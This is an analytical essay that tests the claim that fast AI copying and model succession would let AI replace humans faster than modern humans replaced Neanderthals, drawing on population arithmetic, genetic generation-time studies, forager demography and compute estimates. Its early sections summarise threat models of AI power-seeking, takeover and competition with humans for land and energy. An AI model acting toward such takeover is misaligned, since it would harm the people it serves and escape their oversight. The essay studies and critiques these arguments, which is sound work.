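# AI copying and model succession compared with human generations and the slow replacement of earlier hominins

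## The argument and the quantities it compares

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia and were close relatives of modern humans. Both are hominins, the group made up of modern humans and their extinct relatives. Modern humans spread into Neanderthal territory and replaced the Neanderthals over thousands of years. Some people who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as a precedent for a new and perhaps more capable population replacing an existing one. They argue that AI systems might replace modern humans in the same way, and perhaps much faster, because a computer can copy a trained system in minutes, while a human generation takes two or three decades.

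Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Modern humans took a long time to replace the Neanderthals because people reproduce slowly.
2. Operators can copy AI systems quickly, and developers replace old models with new ones often.
3. The process that displaced the Neanderthals would therefore run much faster with AI in the place of modern humans.

Premise 3 is really a conclusion. It depends on the assumptions that slow reproduction set the pace of the Neanderthal replacement and that the same process would operate between AI and humans.

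The comparison came up in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk post. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) had set out the conditions under which an AI system would have good reason to try to take over the world. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, replied that he worried less about this than most readers of the forum. He argued that war is wasteful and risky, that trade is usually more beneficial, and that AIs would be unlikely to unite against humans.

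Erich Grunewald replied on 25 July 2024 that everything on Barnett's list also held between modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence had drawbacks, the Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, no single human controlled everything, and human groups probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals still died out, in Grunewald's view largely because of what modern humans did. He argued that if it proves very hard to give AIs the goals people intend, AIs could compete with people for land and energy, as modern humans did with Neanderthals. He added that the AI population "may be far larger, and grow more rapidly" than the human one, much as the modern human population was probably larger and faster-growing than the Neanderthal one. He called the analogy imperfect and inconclusive, but counted it among several reasons for concern.

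Grunewald's point is about relative growth. He does not mention how long a human generation lasts or how long it takes to make a copy, so his comment supports the choice of precedent more than it supports premise 1. In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, though he thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was weak. He disputed the much stronger claim that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. One extinction can show that such an outcome is possible, but a calculation of how fast it would happen with AI is not evidence that it would start.

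*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, makes a similar case for worrying about numbers without relying on Neanderthals. Its example is an imaginary population of highly skilled humans on another planet, huge and growing rapidly, who try to bring down civilization over the internet.

The clearest statement of premise 2 is in an older paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which discusses machine minds that might have interests of their own. Shulman and Bostrom note that software reproduces exactly and quickly if hardware is available, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. They also note that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a finished copy of the newest edition, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and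 produces a baby. Premise 2 does not distinguish this kind of turnover from population growth, although they are different processes.

### Generation time and growth rate

Generation time, written T, is the average age of parents at the birth of their offspring. For example, a woman who has children at 20, 25 and 30 has them at an average age of 25. Biologists also use other definitions. Bienvenu and Legendre (2015), in *A New Approach to the Generation Time in Matrix Population Models*, call generation time "more of an intuitive notion than a well-defined quantity" and list three measures: the time a population takes to grow by its net reproductive rate, the age at which members of a cohort can expect to reproduce, and the mean age of mothers at birth in a population with a stable age structure. The three are similar for people. Nobody has settled what the term means for AI. A generation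 might last minutes if each new copy counts as an offspring, but it lasts months if each new model does.

The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in a population per year. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) fits a curve to United Nations population projections and estimates a growth rate of about 0.88 percent a year for 2025, falling to about 0.49 percent by 2050. Doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by r. At a steady 0.88 percent, the world's population would double in about 79 years.

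One formula connects these quantities. Let R be the factor by which a population grows per generation. If it multiplies by R every T years, and also grows continuously at rate r, then R must equal e raised to the power rT, and so

r = ln(R) / T

If 100 newborn girls, including those who die young, have a total of 105 daughters over their lives, R is 1.05. With a generation time of 25 years, r is 0.0488 / 25, or about 0.00195, so the population grows by roughly 0.2 percent a year and doubles in about 355 years. If R stays at 1.05 but the generation time falls to six months, the growth rate rises fiftyfold, to about 9.8 percent a year, and the doubling time falls to about seven years. The intuition that short AI generations must mean fast AI growth is based on this arithmetic.

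The formula is exact only when T means the time a population takes to grow by the factor R, which is the default definition in *gen_time*, a software function for calculating generation times. If T is instead the average age of parents, the formula is an approximation. McLaughlin, in *Age-Structured Populations*, a set of university course notes, uses this approximation as the starting guess for solving a longer equation that includes survival and births at every age. The error is usually small. If half of all births are to mothers aged 20 and half to mothers aged 30, the approximation is off by about 0.1 percent at R = 1.05 and a little over 1 percent at R = 2.

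The formula also shows that "people reproduce slowly" can mean either that T is long or that R is barely above 1. A population with the same 25-year generations in which each woman leaves two daughters doubles every 25 years. Over a thousand years it would double 40 times and grow by a factor of about a trillion, which no real population could keep up. So a long generation time can't by itself explain why a human population expanded slowly over thousands of years. R also has to stay close to 1 on average, because of deaths, low fertility, shortage of food or something else. Premise 1 relies on T when much of the explanation may lie in R.

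If an operator starts a new AI copy every few minutes and deletes an old one each time, turnover is extremely fast but the population doesn't grow. R is 1, so ln(R) is zero, and the growth rate is zero however short T is.

### What there is to count on the AI side

The weights of an AI model are the file of learned numbers that training produces. If a company copies that file to a second data centre and loads it there, it has a second system with the same abilities, without any further training. An instance is one running copy of a model. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If each agent is one running copy, that is roughly 10,000 instances.

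Lo and Zhao themselves define an instance differently, as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of some reference model. A larger model then counts as several instances, so the size of the AI population measures computing power. Zaccone and colleagues count each humanoid robot as one and exclude software agents. A headline about AIs outnumbering people could be based on any of these units.

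Model succession is the replacement of one released model by a newer one, for example when a company withdraws last year's chatbot and moves its users to this year's. A lineage is a series of models or organisms in which each inherits traits from the one before. Successive chatbots from one company form a lineage if the developers carry over training data, methods or weights. Lo and Zhao use "lineage" to mean all the instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as those of one model family.

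The formula is also hard to apply to growth that doesn't come from reproduction. Human populations grow because existing people have children, so more people means more births. Zaccone and colleagues call this replicative growth and contrast it with direct production, where existing units don't have to produce the new ones. Today's humanoid robots are made in factories. In one adoption scenario, which Zaccone and colleagues present as conditional and not as a forecast, the number of these robots grows from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. That is an average growth rate of about 46 percent a year, or a doubling every year and a half, and the conventional manufacturing they model for those years does not rely on robots building robots. The scenario therefore has a growth rate but no obvious T. Software doesn't fit neatly into either category, because every copy has an original, but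 a person or a program starts it on hardware made in a factory.

### Growth, replacement and change in traits

"Fast" can describe three processes, and the argument needs a different premise for each of them.

The simplest is growth, a rise in the number of individuals. To show that AI populations would grow fast, one needs a high r for instances, which requires quick copying, enough hardware to run the copies, and someone willing to pay for them. It doesn't require new models, since a company could copy a single set of weights many thousands of times without ever releasing a successor.

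The speed at which one population replaces another depends on the difference between their growth rates. Suppose that group A makes up 1 percent of the people in a region and group B the other 99 percent, and that A grows 0.2 percentage points a year faster than B. For the shares to reverse, the ratio of A to B has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes ln(9,801) / 0.002, or about 4,600 years. If the gap were 20 percentage points, it would take about 46 years. Much of the support for Premise 3 comes from this kind of calculation, which is itself sound.

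But this only gives each group's share of the total. Suppose A grows at 0.3 percent a year and B at 0.1 percent, with unlimited room. After those 4,600 years, B is down to 1 percent of the total, but it has 99 times as many people as at the start, and nobody has displaced them. For B to die out, its growth rate has to fall below zero and stay there, and anyone making the argument has to explain what pushes it down. On limited land, the obvious candidate is competition for food and territory. With his remark about land and energy, Grunewald tries to supply an equivalent for AI, and his comment depends more on that remark than on the one about population growth.

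Formal models make the gap easy to see, because their builders have to put the missing step in by hand. Zaccone and colleagues assume in their baseline that robots have no effect on human births and deaths. Robots can overtake people in number under that assumption without a single person fewer as a result, and the three say outright that a numerical crossover does not imply displacement. Lo and Zhao do let AI affect human growth, but the direction depends on what the AI does. In their model some AI activity is "aligned", meaning that it provides a service to humans at a cost to the AI's own replication, and the rest is "self-directed". The human growth rate is then

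human growth = baseline + exposure × (aligned share × benefit − self-directed share × harm)

where exposure rises with the number of AI instances per person. If benefit and harm are equally strong, a larger AI population raises human growth when more than half of its activity is aligned and lowers it when less than half is. Fast AI growth makes the effect bigger in either case. It doesn't determine the sign. So for replacement the argument needs an extra premise about conflict or competition, and nothing about copying speed can stand in for it.

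Model succession is also a replacement, but of one AI population by another. If a data centre runs 1,000 instances of an old model on Monday and 1,000 of its successor on Tuesday, the replacement is complete within a day and no human has lost anything to it. This is evidence of how quickly AI systems can displace each other on shared hardware. It would be relevant to people only if they depended on a resource that AI could take over in a similar way.

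The remaining process is evolution, which biologists define as change in inherited traits. It requires heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that they pass on to their descendants. Natural selection is the spread of some of these variants because their carriers leave more descendants. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again. If some males are more prone to this than others and their sons take after them, the variation is heritable, and selection occurs if the tendency spreads because those males father more cubs.

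Hendrycks argues that AI development can meet the same conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate more than others. AI agents could differ in their goals or planning ability, developers could build new agents by customizing old ones, and users could favour the more accurate or adaptable ones. Hendrycks adds that such change depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, as one AI generation. This gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, a number they call M.

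Here the argument relies on its most demanding premise, that AI systems vary in ways their successors inherit, that selection acts on this variation, and that a training cycle is the right unit to count. Rapid copying doesn't support any part of this premise, since thousands of instances with identical weights have no differences in those weights for selection to act on. The Neanderthal precedent adds little support, because one population can replace another without either evolving during the replacement, if the newcomers have the advantage when they arrive. If modern humans replaced the Neanderthals in roughly this way, a high M would indicate how quickly AI systems might change, but very little about how quickly they might replace anyone.

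## How slowly hominin populations grew and replaced one another

Premise 1 claims that prehistoric people reproduced slowly and that this set the pace at which the Neanderthals disappeared. We have decent evidence on the first claim. Rough genetic estimates of generation times over the past 250,000 years look long, and archaeological estimates of long-run population growth among foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, look low. But forager populations in recent centuries have often grown far faster than the archaeological rates, with generations of ordinary human length, so something other than generation time must have kept the long-run rates down.

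### The length of a human generation

Geneticists estimate past generation times from DNA. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) puts the average over that period at 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4 years. Fathers were 30.7 years old on average when they conceived a child, and mothers were 23.2.

The method uses new mutations, the changes in a child's DNA that neither parent has. Single-letter mutations come in six types, and the mix of types that parents pass on shifts as they age. Wang and colleagues measured this shift in 1,247 Icelandic families whose parents' ages were on record. They then took 25.3 million variants in the DNA of people from around the world. A program called GEVA had estimated when each variant first arose as a new mutation. They sorted the variants into 100 periods, going back 10,000 generations, and looked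 for the mother's and father's ages that best matched the mix of mutation types in each period.

This method estimates that the average generation was longest about 38,000 years ago, at 29.8 years, and fell to 24.9 years by about 6,400 years ago. Most of the change was in the age of fathers, because the average age of mothers hardly changed until recently. If this is right, modern humans had unusually long generations around the time Neanderthals were disappearing. The standard errors on the two generation lengths are 4.1 and 3.5 years, though, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

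Ragsdale and Thornton published a critique the same year and concluded that the results were "predominantly driven by nonbiological artifacts". They thought GEVA's dates were noisy and biased, and they got different histories from two other dating programs. They also pointed out that the results require the ancestors of African and non-African people to have differed 250,000 years ago, whereas most estimates put the split between Eurasians and West Africans closer to 75,000 years ago.

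In their reply, *Robust inference of historical human generation times*, Wang, Rogers and Hahn (2023) argued that their African sample was not exclusively West African and that populations within Africa had already diverged by then. They accepted that the predicted and observed mutation mixes look like a poor match when plotted. In their own check, three of the six mutation types fit well, two fit fairly well and one did not fit at all. They also averaged the results from the other two dating programs. One gave 32.0 years for fathers and 25.9 for mothers, and the other gave 37.1 and 26.5, so the averages over both sexes are about 29 and 32 years.

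Wang and colleagues read this as support for their original conclusions. It supports the rough average generation time much more than the ups and downs, since the correlation between the original history and the new ones was only 0.51 for one program and 0.30 for the other. They also concede that they can't get reasonable generation times without correcting for an unexplained mismatch between the Icelandic mutations and the youngest variants. The correction assumes that parents in the most recent period were about as old as the Icelandic parents, so the average isn't fully independent of the data from modern Iceland.

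*Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution of the mutation spectrum in humans* casts further doubt on the estimated rises and falls in generation time. For each pair of mutation types, it calculated the past generation times that would explain the ratio between them. No plausible history of generation times explained all the ratios at once, which suggests that other factors also changed the mix of mutations and produced some of the apparent changes in parents' ages.

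Generation times can also be compared using the lengths of Neanderthal DNA fragments, a method that doesn't depend on the mutation mix. People outside Africa carry these fragments, which break into shorter pieces with each generation. A population that has had more generations since the interbreeding should therefore have shorter fragments. *Different historical generation intervals in human populations inferred from Neanderthal fragment lengths and mutation signatures* used this to infer large differences in generation time between Eurasian and American groups, lasting tens of thousands of years. The inference depends on all the fragments coming from a single episode of interbreeding, and the study offers further evidence that they did.

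The choice among these estimates hardly matters for the comparison with AI. *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans* allowed for 25 to 33 years per generation, based on a survey of foraging, undeveloped and industrialized societies. If growth per generation, R, stays constant, going from 25 to 33 years lowers the annual growth rate by about a quarter. The choice matters more for dating, because genetic methods measure time in generations, which researchers must then convert to years. An event 1,500 generations ago would be 37,500 years old at 25 years per generation and 49,500 years old at 33.

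### Long-run growth in the archaeological record

The most direct evidence of prehistoric population growth comes from radiocarbon dates. More people leave more hearths, bones and other datable remains, so the number of dates from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), Zahid, Robinson and Kelly added up 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, allowing for the error in each date and for older remains being more likely to have decayed. The forager population there grew by about 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago.

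At 0.04 percent a year, a population doubles in about 1,730 years, or 64 generations of 26.9 years. R is then about 1.011.

These people lived long after the last Neanderthals and on another continent, so the figure can't be applied directly to Ice Age Europe. But Zahid and colleagues found about the same rate in published data for Australia, for North America as a whole and for Europe during its transition to farming. They suggest that global climate or something in human biology kept long-run growth at this level, since these populations lived in very different environments and got their food in different ways.

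When a population grows this slowly, small changes in births and deaths affect its growth rate much more than any realistic change in the age of parents. Using survival data from modern hunter-gatherers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that women would need 4.11 births each to keep a population growing at 0.04 percent a year. At 4.15 births, an increase of 1 percent, the growth rate doubles. A 1 percent rise in the chance of surviving to the average age of motherhood has nearly the same effect. With R unchanged, the average age of parents would have to halve to double the growth rate.

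The long-run growth rate of 0.04 percent is an average of rises and falls that mostly cancelled out. Over periods of a hundred years, growth and decline in the Wyoming and Colorado data were often more than ten times that rate. The population therefore didn't stay near zero growth for thousands of years, which would be odd if a few extra births could speed up its growth.

### Why foragers did not grow faster

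Anthropologists find that living forager populations are growing at rates that could not have lasted. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) compiled birth and death rates for ten small societies, five of them hunter-gatherers with little outside contact. All ten were growing, and the hunter-gatherers averaged 1.1 percent a year. In a larger sample of 55 subsistence societies, 40 were growing by more than 1 percent a year.

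At 1 percent a year, a population of 10,000 would reach 8 billion in about 1,360 years, or some 50 generations. Modern humans have existed for at least 150,000 years and were foragers for most of that time, so their population can't have grown that fast for long, a problem known as the forager population paradox.

The table gives the growth rates and resulting doubling times of the five hunter-gatherer societies. The last column, from one of Gurven and Davison's tests, shows how often disaster years would have to occur to cancel all growth if child deaths rose fivefold and adult deaths twentyfold in each one.

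| Society | Growth per year | Doubling time | Interval between disasters that cancels growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi (southern Africa) | 0.17% | 408 years | 110 years |
| Hiwi (South America) | 0.39% | 178 years | 73 years |
| Agta (Philippines) | 0.50% | 139 years | 49 years |
| Hadza (East Africa) | 1.38% | 50 years | 13 years |
| Ache (South America) | 2.64% | 26 years | 7 years |

The Ache doubled about once per generation, and they did it with ordinary human pregnancies and childhoods.

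One response to the paradox is that these societies are a poor guide to the past. Colonial governments had stopped some of the fighting around them, and the Ache were expanding in an unusual period after a war in Paraguay. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, checked this against older records. They used tax rolls from the 1550s onwards that counted the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, then hunter-gatherers with a few domestic reindeer. In good periods the Sámi grew by 1 to 3 percent a year, long before modern medicine. A simulation of foragers and their food supply, which the ecologist Gary Belovsky built without using observed growth rates, produced growth of 0.4 to 3 percent a year in growth phases. The capacity for fast growth therefore seems to be old.

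Gurven and Davison tried four ways of bringing population growth down to zero. Changing only births or only deaths would require implausible rates. Average fertility across the ten societies would have to fall from 6.0 births per woman to 3.8, or average life expectancy at birth from about 35 years to about 21. Only seven of 75 small societies without birth control had fewer than four births per woman. In most of the ten societies, random variation from year to year would have to be 20 to 50 times larger than what they observed. Making good and bad years affect people of different ages at the same time also has too little effect in most societies.

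Disasters can hold long-term growth near zero in slow-growing populations such as the Ju/'hoansi. For the faster-growing Ache, a disaster year of the worst kind would have to come every seven years to have the same effect. The worst scenarios kill about as large a share of the population as the epidemics that followed first contact with outsiders in Amazonia, which killed roughly 30 percent on average. The ethnographic record contains nothing close to losses of that size every few years.

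Gurven and Davison consider a combination of disasters and somewhat lower fertility or survival the most realistic explanation for slow population growth. If disasters alone offset the growth of an average hunter-gatherer population, one of the worst kind would have to occur every 21 years. If women have five births each and mortality is 20 percent higher, one every 120 years is enough. That seems possible, although the evidence for it is mostly that the alternatives seem less plausible. It also partly supports premise 1, because lower fertility is slow reproduction in the sense of a low R.

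Models of early migration sometimes include disasters. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* simulates the spread of people through Sahul, the Ice Age landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea. In each generation, every occupied area has a 14 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills about half of its inhabitants. With 27-year generations, these losses offset about 0.36 percent of growth a year. That could keep the Ju/'hoansi population from growing, but the Hadza and the Ache would still grow.

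Tallavaara and Jørgensen have a different explanation, and I think it is the one that matters most for premise 1.

In their view, foragers can multiply quickly for a few decades, but their numbers can't stay above what the local plants and animals support. The Sámi records fit this. The number of taxpayers in the Finnish region rose quickly and then crashed between 1645 and 1655, while the communities complained about scarce game, poverty and hunger. War explains another crash, so food was not the only limit.

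They also tested what radiocarbon dates can detect. They took Belovsky's simulated population, which rises and crashes every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic dating errors and built the kind of curve archaeologists use. The booms and crashes did not show up in the curve. When the food supply was constant, the curve was almost flat. When the food supply rose over time, the curve showed growth of 0.1 percent a year, close to the 0.07 percent a year by which the environment had improved.

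On this reading, the 0.04 percent growth rate from Wyoming and Colorado mostly measures how fast the land's capacity to support people rose. We can learn little from it about births and deaths, and Tallavaara and Jørgensen warn that calculations like the one that gave 4.11 births per woman may be meaningless. Growth is still sensitive to small changes in births, because that follows from the arithmetic.

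The two explanations are compatible, because Gurven and Davison don't specify what causes the deaths in their disaster years, and these could include famines after a population has outgrown its food supply. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe across the last glacial-interglacial transition* similarly assumes that forager populations in Ice Age Europe grew by default, so researchers have to explain what stopped the growth.

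### The replacement formula

Gurven and Davison briefly cite evidence that fast population growth helped other humans outcompete Neanderthals in western Europe some 35,000 to 55,000 years ago. These dates bracket the whole process, and replacement in any one region could have taken much less time.

To see how a difference in growth becomes a replacement, let A be the number of modern humans and B the number of Neanderthals, growing at constant rates r_A and r_B. The ratio of A to B, which is also the odds that a randomly chosen person belongs to A, is multiplied by e raised to the power (r_A − r_B)t after t years. Taking logarithms gives

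time = ln(final odds / initial odds) / (r_A − r_B)

With a gap of 0.2 percent a year, going from 1 percent of the total to 99 percent takes the 4,600 years calculated earlier. The formula also works backwards. For a replacement of a given length, it gives the advantage that the newcomers must have had, here with generations of 26.9 years:

| Time from 1% to 99% | Generations | Gap in annual growth | Advantage in growth per generation |
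|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 37 | 0.92% | 28% |
| 2,500 years | 93 | 0.37% | 10% |
| 5,000 years | 186 | 0.18% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 372 | 0.09% | 2.5% |
| 20,000 years | 743 | 0.05% | 1.2% |

If one group has a 5 percent advantage, its parents have 105 surviving children for every 100 born to the same number of parents in the other group. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed this difference. Over a single century, it would also have been smaller than the ordinary swings that Zahid and colleagues found among American foragers, so the group with the advantage could have shrunk relative to the other for several generations in a row.

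The newcomers' starting share of the population has little effect on how long replacement takes. With a 0.2 percent gap in growth rates, they take about 5,750 years to reach 99 percent of the total if they start at 0.1 percent, and about 3,400 years if they start at 10 percent. A tenfold error in the estimated Neanderthal population would therefore not change the answer much, as long as the growth rates stay constant.

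If modern humans had grown at a forager rate of 1.1 percent a year while Neanderthal numbers stayed level, their share of the population would have risen from 1 to 99 percent in about 840 years. At the Ache rate, it would have taken about 350 years, or 13 generations. Modern humans could reproduce fast enough to replace Neanderthals within centuries, so something else must have slowed a replacement that took thousands of years. Modern humans may have been short of food, or Neanderthals may have been nearly as good at living in Europe. Perhaps modern humans replaced them quickly in each valley but took a long time to reach the next one. The formula can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats a continent as a single well-mixed population. It also leaves out interbreeding, which Neanderthal DNA in people today shows took place.

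### Mortality gaps and their units

A growth advantage can come from fewer deaths instead of more births. Ezra Zubrow's 1989 model of Neanderthal extinction relies on a small difference in mortality. The time unit strongly affects the result of any such model.

Suppose that both groups have the same number of births, but Neanderthals survive at 98 percent of the modern human rate. If this difference applies once per generation, modern humans take 455 generations, or about 12,200 years, to go from 1 to 99 percent of the combined population. If the difference applies every year, the same change takes 455 years, or about 17 generations. The annual difference compounds, so over 27 years it leaves Neanderthals with only 58 percent of the modern human chance of living to the average age of parenthood.

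Replacement can also be faster in a simulation than the formula predicts for other reasons. If the two groups start at equal size, the odds only have to rise from 1:1 to 99:1, which halves the time. If a shrinking population has trouble finding mates or hunting partners, its growth rate falls further as it declines, so the gap between the two groups' growth rates widens instead of staying constant. Using a fast Neanderthal extinction as a benchmark for AI therefore requires checking which of these assumptions produced the speed.

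### Replacement without any advantage

One group can also replace another by luck. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) proposed a model of Neanderthal replacement in which neither species has an advantage and the outcome depends on chance and migration.

In a simplified version, ten territories each have room for one band, and they start with five modern human bands and five Neanderthal bands. When a band dies out, an offshoot of a randomly chosen band takes its place. Gurven and Davison cite a simulation in which a local band lasts 533 years on average. At that rate, one species would hold all ten territories after about 3,400 years on average, and each species would be equally likely to do so.

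If bands of modern humans occasionally migrate from Africa and no new Neanderthals arrive, Neanderthals can hold every territory only temporarily, because more modern humans can always come later. Once modern humans hold every territory, there are no Neanderthals left to return. Given enough time, modern humans therefore end up with all the territories, even if they have no advantage over Neanderthals.

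This explanation is weak because chance works slowly in large populations. With a hundred territories instead of ten, the average time before one species holds all of them rises to about 37,000 years. A steady flow of migrants can shorten it, but then the result depends heavily on the migration rate. The size of the Neanderthal population also matters a great deal in a model like this, though it hardly affects the result of the replacement formula.

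Vaesen and colleagues (2019) argue that inbreeding, the difficulties of very small populations and chance fluctuations might have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct, even without competitors. In that case, modern humans could have moved into land that was becoming empty, and the speed of the replacement would be weak evidence of how fast they reproduced.

### What shorter generations would have changed

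Premise 1 is that modern humans would have replaced the Neanderthals sooner if human generations had been shorter. That is true if the advantage per generation stays fixed. With a 5 percent advantage, modern humans would take about 186 generations to go from 1 to 99 percent of the population, which is 5,000 years with human generations and 93 years with six-month generations.

It is much less clear that the advantage per generation would have stayed fixed. If the food supply rises by 0.04 percent a year, a population living at the limit of that supply grows at the same rate, whatever its generation time. Halving the generation time to about 13 years would only lower R from 1.011 to 1.005. More children would be born per century, but more would die before having children of their own. The forager evidence suggests that long-run growth was closer to this than to the fixed-advantage case.

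Reproductive speed would still have helped after a disaster. A population that loses 30 percent of its members needs about 36 years to recover at 1 percent growth a year, and about 12 years at 3 percent. When a bad winter emptied a valley, the group that recovered faster would have had more people to send into it. Gurven and Davison consider fast recovery a key advantage of modern humans, and it is probably the best argument that reproduction affected the pace of replacement. But the advantage comes from a higher growth rate, which can result from more children surviving as well as from parents having children younger.

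Shorter AI generations would therefore speed up a comparable replacement only if other limits on the number of AIs, such as the supply of computing hardware, also loosened.

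## How many AI instances existing compute can run

The number of AIs that a company's chips run depends on what counts as one AI. For the hardware that OpenAI used to run its models in autumn 2025, defensible answers range from about 60,000, the population of a town, to about 80 million, close to the population of Germany. Anyone who compares numbers of AIs with numbers of people, as Grunewald does, first has to choose what to count as one AI.

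### What counts as one AI

To run a model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of AI chips. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so the operator splits them across several. In the most literal sense, a "copy" of a model is one loaded set of its weights.

One loaded set of weights can serve many users at once. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. To write the next token, the chips read the weights from memory, which takes about as long for one conversation as for several dozen. Operators therefore group conversations so that each pass through the weights adds a token to every conversation in the group. The conversations share the weights but not the text, so each user's exchange stays separate.

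Agents run in the same way. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Conversations and agents are closer than loaded sets to what most people imagine as separate AIs, since each has its own task and record of what has happened so far. But they are short-lived, and a conversation uses the chips only while the model is reading or writing, so the number of conversations drops when fewer people use the service.

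Some researchers count computing power instead, as Lo and Zhao do with their reference model. Others estimate how much computing power a human brain needs and count each such amount as one AI.

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do, so a fast agent that does the work of ten people counts as ten workers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, separates the number of these workers from the share of all tasks they can do. A company that doubles its chips gets twice as many workers with the same skills. When it releases a better model, its workers may be more skilled but fewer, because the new model could need more computing power.

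### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI had the hardware to run. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, produced in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's output in two ways, starting with the hardware. It measured the hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. To convert other chips, Epoch AI (2026) compares how many low-precision calculations each can do per second at its peak. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and estimated that 480,000 were running models for users. The rest were for research and training.

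A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 chip at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, so 480,000 of them could do about 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP a day at their peak. Chips that serve users run far below their peak, and Epoch AI assumed that they reach 5 to 30 percent of it. It estimated around 10^25 FLOP a day, or about 12 percent of the H100 peak.

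A model needs about two FLOP per token for each parameter, or learned number, it uses. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. That comes to 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so 10^25 FLOP a day would be enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI based its other estimate on usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens per message, then added a quarter for outside software that uses OpenAI's models through its API, which gave about 20 trillion tokens a day. When Epoch AI combined the two estimates, the median was about 19 trillion.

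Company figures suggest that 19 trillion tokens a day is roughly the right size. In CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that Google announced a volume of 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. OpenAI (2025) put its API's volume that October at 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, while Epoch AI's assumptions imply only about 4 trillion for the API. But company totals may include the tokens that models read as well as those they write, so these higher figures don't show that 19 trillion is too low.

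Epoch AI used a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million human workers.

This estimate treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also converted tokens to workers using software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers. On these tasks, GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 tokens for each token of human thought. In other work, such as Epoch AI's example of translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

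The combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range from the METR tasks, so it depends heavily on how GPT-5 performs on one kind of work.

### Why the estimate covers only some tasks

The comparison works only for tasks that GPT-5 can complete. If a person takes an hour to fix a program and GPT-5 uses 500,000 tokens to fix it, we can count those tokens as an hour of human work. We can't convert tokens to hours this way for a task that GPT-5 fails however long it runs, and more chips don't help.

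A technician might spend half of each day writing code and the other half replacing parts in a machine room. GPT-5 might do a month of the coding in a day, but it can't replace the parts, so an employer with thousands of human-equivalent AI workers would still need the technician. For the same reason, Epoch AI warns against concluding from its own figure that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. It expects the method to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more of what people do. The result would then be a lower bound on AI's economic effect, since AI will also do some things that no person can.

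Whether 7 million AI workers is a large number depends on the work they do. The world's biggest employer has 2.1 million staff, but the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million. By Epoch AI's rough count, the companies developing the most advanced AI employ only about 10,000 people in total. If all 7 million were good at AI research, they would outnumber the people in that field several hundred times over. For an argument about displacement, the number of AIs in a particular kind of work may therefore matter more than the total.

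### How many run at the same time

Human-equivalent workers are a measure of output over a day, so 7 million workers doesn't mean 7 million copies of GPT-5 running at once. A note to *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, estimates that around 200,000 GPT-5 instances were running at any given time in August 2025. The note gives no calculation, and the website accompanies a book about the danger of superhuman AI. The note also plays down the comparison with a population, because an AI instance is unlikely to be much like a person.

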